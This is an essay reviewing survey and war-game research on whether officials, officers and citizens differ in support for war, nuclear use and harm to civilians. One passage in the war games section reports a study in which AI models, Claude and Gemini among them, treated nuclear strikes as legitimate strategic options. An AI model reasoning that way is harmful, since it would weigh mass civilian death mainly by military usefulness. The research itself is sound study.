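Some people in online panels click without reading, and random clicking shrinks every effect towards zero. For this alone to produce the gap between experts and citizens over democracies, about four in five citizens would have had to click at random. Random clicking also would not reverse an effect, so it cannot explain why the public preferred striking strong countries while the experts were slightly averse to it.

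Education accounts for a little of the gap. Citizens with a college degree were 5.39 points less likely to pick a democracy, compared with 1.44 points for those without one. All the State Department respondents had degrees. Citizens who scored low on ethnocentrism, meaning a preference for one's own cultural group, also avoided democracies more than those who scored high. Scholten and Zhirkov see these results as support for Kertzer's view that much of the elite-public gap comes from education and social attitudes. But education seems to play a smaller role than that in their data, because graduates in the public sample were still more than 10 points away from the experts.

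In comments that Scholten and Zhirkov published with the results, some of the experts complained that the reasons for intervention were too vague and that the scenarios left out most of what a real decision involves. If irritation made them answer carelessly, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The sample is a bigger worry, because all 147 experts came from the State Department and had responded to an advertisement. Pentagon staff might have answered differently.

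### Whether politicians care less about ethics

An aversion to attacking democracies could reflect moral principle or a calculation of American interests. People who think politicians are more hawkish than citizens often assume that politicians give interests more weight. Tobias Risse and Christoph Valentin Steinert tested a version of this assumption in four survey experiments on arms exports, with citizens and members of parliament in Britain and Germany. They varied whether the buyer violated human rights and how much the exporting country stood to gain.

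Risse and Steinert found no evidence that politicians and citizens weighed human rights abuses and benefits differently when judging arms sales, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed*. Both factors significantly affected support for the sales. Respondents in every sample tended to oppose selling arms to abusive governments, even when the benefits were high.

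This null result is more informative than many in Kertzer's meta-analysis because the treatments did change people's answers. But samples of parliamentarians are usually small, so there could still be a modest difference. Selling weapons is also less drastic than using them, so politicians might be as scrupulous as voters about exports but more willing to order an air strike.

Democratic governments often sell arms to abusive regimes, although both their citizens and their legislators say they oppose such sales. This may be because ministers think differently from backbenchers, or because people in office set their own opinions aside when jobs and alliances are at stake. In either case, politicians' private answers to researchers do not reliably predict what their governments do.

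### Officers and veterans

The leader surveys contain little evidence about the armed forces. Kertzer and colleagues invited nine professional groups in 2018, none of them military, although the 2014 wave had included 533 military personnel. Scholars have instead based their arguments about officers on history, smaller surveys and records of international disputes.

Samuel Huntington and Morris Janowitz, who wrote the classic studies of the US officer corps in 1957 and 1960, thought officers were cautious about starting wars because their troops would die, a defeat could end their careers, and they believed civilians underestimated the costs. In Huntington's account, officers see threats everywhere and want more weapons, but rarely want a war. Other scholars have argued that military training makes officers less cautious, because it teaches them to see force as a workable solution to political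 problems and may keep them from considering other solutions.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different decisions. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) reanalysed Richard Betts's published data on the early Cold War. Leaving aside commanders in the field, senior officers were no keener than civilian officials on deployments or war, but were keener on escalation once a war had begun. In the survey behind Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi's *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), which Horowitz and Stam also cite, veterans were more hesitant than others about the initial use of force in many scenarios.

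An officer who believes a government should fight only when it is prepared to win can oppose starting a war, then argue for more bombing once it begins. Officers' caution about starting wars is therefore poor evidence that they will be restrained in fighting them, although they may still be reluctant to use particular weapons, including nuclear ones.

In *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, Sechser (2004) asked whether officers are cautious by conviction or because civilians can punish them for failure. If they are cautious by conviction, states without strong civilian control of the military should initiate military action less often than states with it. He found that they were, on average, more prone to do so.

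Sechser's finding counts against the idea that soldiers are naturally more peaceful than statesmen. It is weaker evidence about individual officers, because Sechser compared states, and states with weak civilian control differ from the rest in other ways. Their armies may also promote a different sort of person. For example, a general who has seized power in a coup has shown a taste for risk that most generals in a democracy never have to show.

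### Leaders who served but never fought

Horowitz and Stam tried to separate the effect of military training from the effect of combat. They recorded the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders counted as having combat experience if they had deployed to a combat zone and faced the risk of death from enemy action. Horowitz and Stam compared these backgrounds with a record of which countries had initiated militarised disputes up to 2001.

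Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start disputes and wars, along with former rebels. Leaders with combat experience were not especially likely to do so, except where civilian control of the military was weak. Horowitz and Stam suggest that military service makes people comfortable with the use of force, and that combat then teaches them the harm it does. They count Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush among the leaders who served without seeing combat.

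Comparing veterans who saw combat with those who didn't is useful because both groups served, so if bold people are more likely to join up, that affects both. Bold people might also seek out the fighting, but that would make combat veterans look more aggressive, so it can't explain why they started fewer disputes. Horowitz and Stam cite one study of the 1948 India-Pakistan war that suggests exposure to combat was effectively random among those who served.

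A survey of ordinary Americans suggests the same. It followed people who were in their last year of high school in 1965. By 1982, veterans the military had sent to Vietnam were significantly more sceptical of an active American foreign policy than veterans who had served elsewhere. The question was not specifically about force. Vietnam was also a defeat, and veterans of a more successful war might have drawn a different lesson.

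Selection into office is harder to rule out. Voters in a democracy may favour more moderate soldiers. Horowitz and Stam note that Dwight Eisenhower became president after the Second World War, while the more aggressive Curtis LeMay and Douglas MacArthur did not. In a dictatorship, the more aggressive soldier may win power. That would explain why combat veterans are more dangerous leaders where civilian control is weak, and it agrees with Sechser's result. If voters do select for moderation, the peaceable record of combat veterans in democracies partly reflects voters' choices as well as the effects of combat.

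### Which elites are more hawkish

Several surveys have found that American foreign policy leaders are more willing than the public to fight for certain allies and partners, and to fight with UN approval. But these surveys cover only the United States, and leaders' answers on Taiwan changed within four years. In 2016, leaders were much less supportive than the public of the United States attacking Iran alone, so they are not generally hawkish. The evidence that officials are more selective than citizens about going to war is stronger, because it comes from two randomised experiments with different samples.

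Senior officers in democracies seem no keener than civilian officials to start wars, but they seem keener to escalate them. That finding rests on old American data comparing officers with other elites, so it doesn't show how officers compare with the public. The claim about heads of state who served in the military but never fought draws on far more cases, but researchers cannot randomly assign leaders' military careers. Researchers know least about elected politicians, who are hard to survey and whose answers about arms exports did not match what their governments do.

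## Using nuclear weapons

Elites in the United States and Germany are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, according to surveys in both countries. The gap between the two groups on going to war, by contrast, changed direction from one scenario to the next. The size and causes of the gap on nuclear use are less clear, and depend partly on the American public, whose willingness to approve nuclear strikes surprised the researchers who measured it.

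### What Americans would approve

Most early research on the nuclear taboo studied political leaders and historical cases. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) instead surveyed ordinary Americans. If people find nuclear use unthinkable, better odds of success should hardly change their answers. Press and colleagues expected a strong aversion to nuclear weapons and wanted to know how large a military advantage would overcome it.

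Respondents read an invented news story about a terrorist group in Syria that had stolen Russian nuclear weapons. The United States could attack the group's base with conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* gives the results for groups of about 150 people each.

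| Chance that the conventional strike works | Prefer the nuclear strike | Would approve of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 20% | about 48% |
| 70% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 45% | 68.6% | 77.2% |

Support for the nuclear strike rose from about a fifth to 51.4% when it had a 20-percentage-point advantage in the chance of success. The groups were small, so each figure has a margin of error of up to 8 points. Support may not have reached a majority, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

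The right-hand column comes from a separate question, which asked whether people would approve of a nuclear strike that had already happened. When the two weapons were equally effective, about 48% would have approved, although only about 20% preferred a nuclear strike. More than a quarter of the group would therefore have accepted a nuclear strike they would not have chosen.

Another group read that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work but would kill about 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike. In this group, 39% preferred the nuclear strike, roughly 30 points lower than when it was twice as likely to work and the death tolls were the same. These respondents cared about civilian deaths, though 52% would still have approved of the nuclear strike after it happened.

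Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons is weak and that most people's answers depend mainly on military usefulness. Even people who preferred conventional weapons when nuclear ones worked better seldom described a taboo. Most of them worried about setting a dangerous precedent, according to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), which discussed an early version of the study.

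Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then gave Americans a choice like the one President Harry Truman faced in 1945. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the scenario respondents read. Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking an aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the fighting reaches a stalemate after 10,000 American deaths. The president can push on to Tehran, which would kill another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran's government into surrender.

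When conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, 67% preferred it to the invasion. Support fell 11 points, to 55.6%, when a nuclear weapon would kill the same number, and another 8 points, to 47.7%, when it would kill 2 million.

Just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the most shocking finding was that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. The 60% figure is accurate for approval, but fewer than half would have chosen the strike themselves.

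Sagan and Valentino also tested a version with a diplomatic option, in which Iran's supreme leader would give up political power but stay on as a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Adding this third option cut support for the strike by 15 points. The people who rejected the deal can't have been thinking only about saving soldiers, because the deal would have saved them too. Preble attributes their answers to a hunger for vengeance, and notes that Iran had started the war in the story, so Americans might be less willing to strike a country that had not attacked them.

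*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans in September and October 2024, more than a year before the United States went to war with Iran. Different versions of the scenario varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war. About 14% of respondents chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the scenario did not mention American deaths, and 50% chose it when 40,000 soldiers would die. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from about 15% to 36% between the same two versions.

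Even to save 40,000 soldiers, fewer people chose either strike than in Sagan and Valentino's experiment, where the strikes would save 20,000. But this is poor evidence that Americans have become more restrained, because of how Slovic and colleagues recruited their sample. They took equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from paid volunteers on an online panel, and 85% of participants had been to college.

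Slovic and colleagues also found that adding an option changed some people's choices. Half of the participants first chose between the ground war and the strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6% chose the strike. When the smaller strike was added, 40% chose one of the two strikes, mostly the smaller one. Many of those who switched called it the lesser evil, although the ground war was still available and would have killed far fewer people. Presidents also choose from options that officers draw up, so those officers may have more influence than their formal role suggests. However, the participants were ordinary Americans, and experienced officials may be harder to sway.

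Americans seem to dislike nuclear weapons as such, but for many of them a large enough military advantage outweighs that dislike. None of these experiments shows that the public treats nuclear weapons like any other bomb. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin varied the weapon, its effectiveness and the expected civilian deaths in a conjoint experiment. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that the type of weapon mattered even when effectiveness and expected civilian deaths were the same.

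### American officers and European parliamentarians

If the public would approve a nuclear strike, preventing one may depend on elites. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether elites can be relied on to prevent one. He ran parallel survey experiments on two samples of the US public, one before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and one after it began, and on a group of US military officers and strategists after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. The abstract gives no percentages.

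Logan was right to include a wartime public sample, because if he had compared the officers only with citizens surveyed before the invasion, fear of a war with Russia could have explained the difference. His elite sample also includes the people closest to a nuclear decision, whom most of the surveys about sending troops lacked.

For *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe*, Onderco and Smetana (2021) surveyed 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and 2,020 citizens in 2020. The United States keeps about 20 nuclear bombs at a German air base, and German pilots might have to drop them in a war. Respondents imagined a war between NATO and Russia in the Baltic states and considered four ways of using the bombs. Two were demonstration explosions over an empty area, one to stop a Russian invasion and one to respond to a Russian demonstration explosion. The others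 were an attack on Russian troops to gain a military advantage and an attack on Kaliningrad after a Russian nuclear strike on NATO forces.

| Statement (percentages) | Members of parliament | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with using the bombs (average of four scenarios) | 7 | 14 |
| Disagree with using them (average of four scenarios) | 77 | 58 |
| Agree with answering a Russian demonstration explosion in kind | 13 | 18 |
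| The bombs deter nuclear attacks on NATO | 57 | 34 |
| The United States should withdraw them without preconditions | 32 | 41 |

Both groups strongly opposed nuclear use, the parliamentarians more so. The gap in agreement is small, and 7% of this sample is only about seven people. The gap in disagreement is much larger, at 19 points, but 12 of those points come from citizens more often saying they didn't know. The public was therefore less sure than the parliamentarians, as well as somewhat more willing to use the bombs.

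The parliamentarians were also more likely than the public to believe in nuclear deterrence and less likely to want an unconditional withdrawal of nuclear weapons. So their opposition to using these weapons does not come from a general dislike of them. Many seem to think that the weapons keep the peace but should never be used.

The German public's opposition contrasts sharply with the American results, but the questions were very different. The German survey did not say how many NATO soldiers a nuclear strike would save, so respondents had less reason to accept one. Germans have also long opposed nuclear weapons. *German public opinion on nuclear weapons*, which covers surveys from 2000 to 2023, reports that Germans opposed their use and their presence on German soil in almost every survey of the past 20 years. Onderco and Smetana collected their data before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine,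 which may have changed some minds in both groups.

In *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022), Smetana and Onderco again found gaps between German parliamentarians and citizens, including on nuclear use. That article also covers NATO's nuclear bombs in Germany and may use the same survey, so it is safer not to treat it as independent confirmation.

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed British parliamentarians and citizens about nuclear and chemical strikes. The Peace Research Center Prague, which announced the results, calls the gaps between the two groups substantial but gives neither the percentages nor the direction. Comparing the two weapons separates an aversion to nuclear weapons from an aversion to terrible weapons in general. An earlier experiment, *The lesser evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023), found that 2,350 American and British citizens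 were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, although they correctly judged that nuclear weapons do more harm.

### Whether knowledge makes people more restrained

According to Logan, the elite-public gap exists because most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them. Someone who has hardly considered what a nuclear strike would do may rely only on the success rates in the story. An officer who has studied nuclear war will also think of retaliation, fallout and allies' reactions, even if the story leaves them out.

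The claim about public ignorance is plausible. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 30% of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with US nuclear weapons policy, and 43% with the effects of nuclear weapons. Respondents rated their own familiarity, so actual knowledge may be lower.

Logan's evidence for the explanation comes from differences within the public. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about them, were less likely to support nuclear use, which brought their answers closer to those of the officers and strategists. This suggests that people can be restrained without holding office. It also gives some support to Kertzer's view that elites and citizens of similar background think alike, although Kertzer counts expertise as part of what makes someone an elite.

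But Logan could not randomly assign knowledge, and people may learn more about nuclear weapons because they already oppose them. A better test is to give people information and see whether they change their minds. In a 2025 experiment, Sagan and Valentino showed Americans arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they might hear them in a real crisis. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that most messages had limited effects, which counterarguments largely cancelled out. The exception was the warning that American nuclear use might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That argument lowered support even after people had read the case against it. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

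Information can make people more restrained, as Logan's explanation requires, but the only kind with a lasting effect concerned the precedent that nuclear use would set, which opponents of nuclear use had also raised in the Syrian experiment. If officers and strategists hold back for the same reason, their restraint comes more from prudence than from moral principle. It might weaken if the enemy had already used nuclear weapons, or if officers and strategists thought nobody would follow the precedent.

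Onderco and Smetana suggest a related explanation for the German parliamentarians' responses: politicians hear more of the diplomatic language in which nuclear use is unacceptable, and know more about its consequences. Logan's explanation would apply to any well-informed citizen, but this one gives more weight to what politicians hear from the people around them. The German survey did not measure knowledge, so its results cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

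A gap could also arise because elites and the public differ in their mix of sexes and parties. Figures from Slovic and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect for the United States. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to support the smaller strike when both strikes were available. An officer corps that is 85% male would be about 3 points less supportive than a public that is half female. Party might have the opposite effect. Before the larger strike was an option, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose the smaller one. If 70% of officers were Republicans and the rest Democrats, they would be about 5 points more supportive than an evenly divided public. The two effects would largely cancel out, so neither sex nor party is likely to explain a large gap. In Germany, supporters of different parties shared the opposition to nuclear use.

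Traits that most surveys do not record could matter more. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes they regard as punitive, including support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and the view that some people deserve to suffer. About 10% of people with none or one of these attitudes chose the smaller strike at first, compared with 35% of those with two to four and 47% of those with five or more. The public sample was split roughly equally between these groups. If an elite sample had 50% in the least punitive group, 30% in the middle and 20% in the most punitive, its support would be about 6 points lower than the public's, even if its members had learned nothing from the job. Slovic and colleagues also found that the party gap almost disappeared among equally punitive people. This is not very surprising, because their list includes gun rights, abortion and closing the southern border,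 on which the parties are already far apart.

Elites might also be hiding their real views, since a politician or officer has more to lose than a citizen if a willingness to use nuclear weapons becomes public. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit to a particular opinion. People in one group see, for example, three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in another group see the same three plus a statement in favour of using nuclear weapons. If the two groups agree with an average of 1.50 and 1.75 statements, about 25% of people agree with the added one. If only 12% say so when asked directly, about 13% are concealing their view.

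*The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* reports three such experiments, which found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misstate their views on chemical weapons when researchers ask directly. Concealment on that scale could easily account for the gap in agreement between German parliamentarians and citizens. If 17% of both groups privately favoured using the bombs, but 10% of parliamentarians and 3% of citizens hid it, the survey would have produced the same result. Concealment is a weaker explanation for Logan's results within the public, because well-informed citizens have no political career to protect, though they may know better than others which answer sounds respectable.

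Some of the public's apparent support may come from careless answers, which inflate support for any unpopular option. The German survey offered three ways to agree, three to disagree and "I don't know", so someone who answered at random would agree about 43% of the time. If one in five citizens had answered at random and the rest had thought exactly like the parliamentarians, about 14% of the public would have agreed, as the survey found. But about 70% would have disagreed, and only 58% did. Carelessness therefore can't explain the German result by itself. It might explain part of Logan's, since people who don't read the questions will probably also seem to know little.

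Knowledge is still the best-supported explanation, because it fits the differences within the American public and one piece of information lowered support in a randomised experiment. But researchers don't know how much of the gap it explains, and nobody has shown that citizens would be as reluctant as officers if they knew as much.

### A general rule and a hard case

Another survey found no gap between the general public and people with military training. In July and August 2024, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,500 Americans from the general public and from a military-trained sample of active-duty personnel and veterans. According to UMass Amherst, 83% of each group said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. Among the public, 56% supported stricter conditions for any nuclear launch, as did 55%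 of the military-trained sample, and about a third of these people wanted someone besides the president to have oversight.

Most people in the military-trained sample are not elites, so this result does not contradict Logan's. Both groups' most common reasons were environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians, but the military-trained sample was more likely to cite nuclear retaliation against Americans and damage to the norm against nuclear use. The public was more concerned about mass starvation, fire and radiation. Military training may therefore change what people fear about nuclear weapons more than it changes their overall judgement.

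The 83% seems hard to reconcile with the Iran experiments, but the contradiction is much smaller with more comparable data. If 59% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on a city and 83% think such a strike should never be legal, at least 42% must hold both views. That calculation combines surveys from different years, and the 59% measures approval of a president's decision. Slovic and colleagues recorded people's own preferences within weeks of the Human Security Lab survey, and about 32% of their participants chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. With that figure, as few as 15% of Americans need hold both views.

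Most of the remaining difference probably arises because the Iran story includes the number of American soldiers who will die if the president holds back, while the legal question leaves out any harm from restraint. When Slovic and colleagues removed the soldiers' deaths from the story, only about 14% chose a nuclear strike, which is close to the 17% in the Human Security Lab survey who did not say it should never be legal.

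People may also want a rule but make an exception when following it would have bad consequences, as a driver who supports speed limits might speed on the way to hospital. A law or treaty could also bind other countries, so someone can sensibly want every government to give up nuclear weapons but want their own to be able to use them until then. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and disarmament. They cite an earlier survey in which 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the UN treaty that bans them.

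Charli Carpenter, the director of the Human Security Lab, thinks that recent nuclear threats may be strengthening the public's desire for norms and safeguards. A single survey cannot show a trend, but the results show that Americans widely accept the norm when they aren't asked to give up anything for it. The Iran experiments are a better guide to wartime opinion, because a president considering a nuclear strike would tell the public how many soldiers it would save. For the same reason, the agreement between the military-trained sample and the public on a general rule doesn't show that they would agree in a hard case.

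Public opinion could matter in such a case even if elites start out more reluctant. British parliamentarians and American and British government employees were more willing to endorse nuclear first use when the public supported it, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

### War games

War games are closer than surveys to how governments decide. A survey respondent has a few minutes to choose alone between prewritten options, while a team in a war game has to agree on a decision, can propose its own options, and faces the other side's response. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue that the existing research on public attitudes has theoretical flaws that limit what it can explain about nuclear restraint. They cite work on war games, including Reid Pauly's *Would US Leaders Push the Button?*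 (2018), which uses games to look for the sources of nuclear restraint, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer study technology, uncertainty and escalation.

War games also have weaknesses as evidence about elites. A game played only by officials can show that they are restrained, but not that they are more restrained than citizens would be in the same roles. Also, a player who thinks the purpose is to explore a crisis might launch a weapon to see what happens, and one who expects colleagues to read the record might be unusually careful.

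*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used AI models as the players in simulated nuclear crises. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini treated nuclear weapons as legitimate strategic options and mostly discussed what using them would achieve. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. It never expressed horror at nuclear use, but it limited its strikes to military targets, avoided cities or described an attack as a single, controlled step. The study suggests that the human taboo may rest partly on gut reactions to images like those of Hiroshima.

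The American public's answers in the Syrian experiment also depended mostly on what a nuclear weapon would achieve. The models' reasoning therefore seems closer to the public's than to that of the officers and strategists in Logan's survey, who were more reluctant than the public. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. But a government that replaced reluctant advisers with software like the 2026 models could lose some of the restraint that the elite surveys found.

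## Accepting harm to civilians

Commanders rarely face a decision about nuclear weapons, but they must consider civilian deaths whenever they plan an attack near people's homes. In surveys, ordinary citizens care a good deal about foreign civilians until their own soldiers' lives are at stake. Future officers with long training in restraint are more willing to put civilians first, at least in a questionnaire. The comparison between elites and the public is weakest on this topic, because few studies have asked officers and citizens the same questions and none has included legislators.

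Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, describes a "combatant's trilemma": a force wants to complete its mission, protect its own members (force protection) and protect civilians, but can usually manage only two. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon*, an account of Bell's research, gives the example of an enemy outpost next to a civilian house. An air strike destroys the outpost at no risk to the troops but may hit the house. Sending in soldiers spares the house but puts the soldiers in danger. Doing nothing keeps both soldiers and civilians safe but leaves the outpost in place.

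Three legal rules apply to such choices. Distinction forbids direct attacks on civilians. Necessity requires attackers to keep unintended civilian deaths as low as they can. Proportionality forbids an attack if expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage. The law gives no figure for "excessive", and lawyers dispute how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians.

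### American soldiers and foreign civilians

Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, tested whether Americans judge attacks by their military usefulness, by the law or by a moral theory. Under the moral theory, civilians who help an unjust war effort have less protection from harm than those who don't, so a munitions factory worker has less protection than a schoolteacher, while the law protects both equally.

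In August 2017, 3,000 US adults read that the United States had invaded Esor, a fictional country that sheltered terrorists. One group read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, another that they posed no threat, and a third read nothing about a threat. Everyone then chose one option from each of five pairs of air attacks and five pairs of strategies for the whole war. The table shows how much some features of these options changed the chance that respondents chose them.

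| Feature | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Single attacks** | |
| Target is a military commander, not a civilian official | +7.5 |
| Crucial contribution to victory, not an insignificant one | +19.6 |
| About 2,000 civilian deaths, not 0 to 2 | −30.9 |
| **Strategies for the war** | |
| 200,000 US military casualties, not 200 | −32.5 |
| 3 million foreign civilian casualties, not 3,000 | about −20 |
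| 80% chance of victory, not 40% | +12.9 |

In the single attacks, which put no American soldiers at risk, civilian deaths mattered more to respondents than military value. An attack that was crucial to victory but killed 2,000 civilians was about 11 points less popular than a nearly useless one that killed hardly anybody. Respondents mostly ignored whether the civilians were helping Esor's war effort. The imminent threat increased support for the invasion but did not change how much civilian deaths counted.

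These preferences match the law better than they match the moral theory, although few respondents knew the law. Only 7% said they knew a lot about what it requires, while 67% had never heard of the rules or didn't know their content. People evidently don't need legal training to prefer military targets and fewer civilian deaths. Dill and Schubiger suggest that years of public debate in legal terms may have shaped these views, but they did not test this.

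Respondents gave priority to American soldiers when they were at risk. Dill and Schubiger point out that 3 million civilian casualties reduced support for a strategy about as much as 20,000 American ones. This implies that respondents gave one American the weight of about 150 foreigners, but that figure is unreliable because people don't seem to count casualties one by one. The same respondents reacted more strongly to 2,000 civilian deaths in a single attack than to 3 million civilian casualties in a war. They may have judged each number relative to the others they were shown. In the strategies, the highest casualty number was a thousand times the lowest for both Americans and foreign civilians. Going from lowest to highest reduced support by 32.5 points for American casualties and about 20 points for foreign civilian casualties. If respondents judged the numbers this way, American casualties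 mattered about 1.6 times as much as foreign civilian ones.

Dill and Schubiger found no clear sign that respondents followed the proportionality rule, because civilian deaths reduced support by about as much for valuable attacks as for useless ones. That test seems too strict, because someone who adds a fixed amount of support for military value and subtracts a fixed amount for each death will still accept more deaths for a better target, which is consistent with the rule. Sagan and Valentino's *Not Just a War Theory* did find that Americans were less willing to kill civilians when destroying the target would bring a smaller advantage. Most were also willing to risk American soldiers' lives to prevent a larger number of civilian deaths, though with a heavy bias towards the soldiers. The same bias appears in Sagan and Valentino's Iran experiment, in which many Americans approved of destroying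 a city to spare their troops an invasion.

The conjoint experiment in which weapon type mattered in its own right also found that approval of a strike fell as the death toll rose. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 about strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. Approval was 31.5% when a strike would kill "some" people, 21.4% when it would kill "many" and 16.3% when it would kill "a massive amount". Effectiveness mattered less, as raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval from 19.8% to 26.5%.

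Allison and colleagues estimate that, on a five-point scale, switching from a conventional weapon to a nuclear one lowered approval by 0.91, while raising the death toll from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57. They conclude that the death toll had the strongest influence, but these estimates could support a different ranking. The death toll also mattered less than half as much for nuclear strikes as for conventional ones, perhaps because people assume that a nuclear weapon will kill a great many regardless of the scenario's wording. That wording is vague, which makes it hard to know what numbers respondents had in mind. Some respondents may also have regarded people in a munitions factory as fair targets.

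According to Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023), in *Inconstant Care*, air strikes planned in advance rarely kill many civilians. Urgent strikes to rescue troops under fire and ground battles in populated areas are much more likely to do so. Americans are therefore most willing to accept civilian deaths in the kinds of fighting that put civilians at greatest risk.

### Israel, Britain and France

Americans are not unusual in accepting harm to civilians. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a survey experiment in four countries on using nuclear weapons and targeting civilians. Israelis were the most hawkish, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least supportive. In every country, a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons if they were more effective than conventional ones, though support fell as civilian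 deaths rose. Valuing compatriots' lives over foreigners' and wanting retribution helped to explain the differences within each country.

*Inconstant Care* examines "harm-transfer preferences", meaning whether people would rather shift danger onto their own soldiers or onto foreign civilians. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to protect the soldiers. Dill and colleagues considered three possible explanations for these preferences: self-interest, nationalism, and whether people think soldiers have agreed to risk their lives. Nationalism and perceived consent accounted for differences between individuals. Israelis were more nationalistic on average. They were also less likely to think that their soldiers consent to the risk, which makes sense in a country with conscription.

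The finding about consent suggests that if a country with a volunteer army introduced conscription during a long war, its citizens might become less willing to risk soldiers to spare foreign civilians. But beliefs about consent were not randomly assigned, and people who already want to protect the troops may find it easy to believe that soldiers never agreed to die.

### The same scenarios for officers and citizens

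*Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct comparison of elites and the public. The researchers gave the same two wartime scenarios to 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. They then examined whether members of a group agreed with each other, whether relevant facts changed their answers, and whether they resisted bias.

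Officers and academics responded well to relevant facts, but citizens did not. This is a response gap, in the terms used for Kertzer's meta-analysis. It resembles the finding that State Department staff were more selective than the public about which countries to attack. The academics had no military authority, so knowledge of the subject probably explains the gap better than rank does. Inattention among the citizens may also explain some of the gap.

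A group can respond more to the facts without being more restrained. Suppose a citizen would accept 10 civilian deaths for any military target, while an officer would accept 2 for a fuel depot and 30 for the enemy's headquarters. The officer follows the proportionality rule more closely, but would kill more civilians in a war with many important targets. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, which describes the results, gives no death tolls and no overall comparison between officers and citizens. The study is therefore evidence that the two groups reason differently, but it doesn't show which would accept more deaths.

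The experts also disagreed widely with one another about how many deaths would be excessive. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the institute that nobody could name the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the study, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Two officers who know the law equally well could therefore approve very different strikes, perhaps because of their politics, orders or habits.

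Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, although Israeli citizens are more hawkish than American citizens. If these results are comparable, the views of officers and citizens must differ in at least one of the two countries. For example, if American officers and citizens would both accept 20 deaths in some scenario, Israeli citizens would accept more than 20 and Israeli officers fewer.

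But the surveys of citizens asked different questions, so this is only a hint. Statman called Israeli officers far less tolerant than their international counterparts, but the only other officers in the study were American. He also helped to write the Israeli military's ethical code and often lectures to its officers, who may have known which answers fit the code. The Israeli officers answered before the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so their replies don't show how Israeli forces fought in it.

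### What training changes

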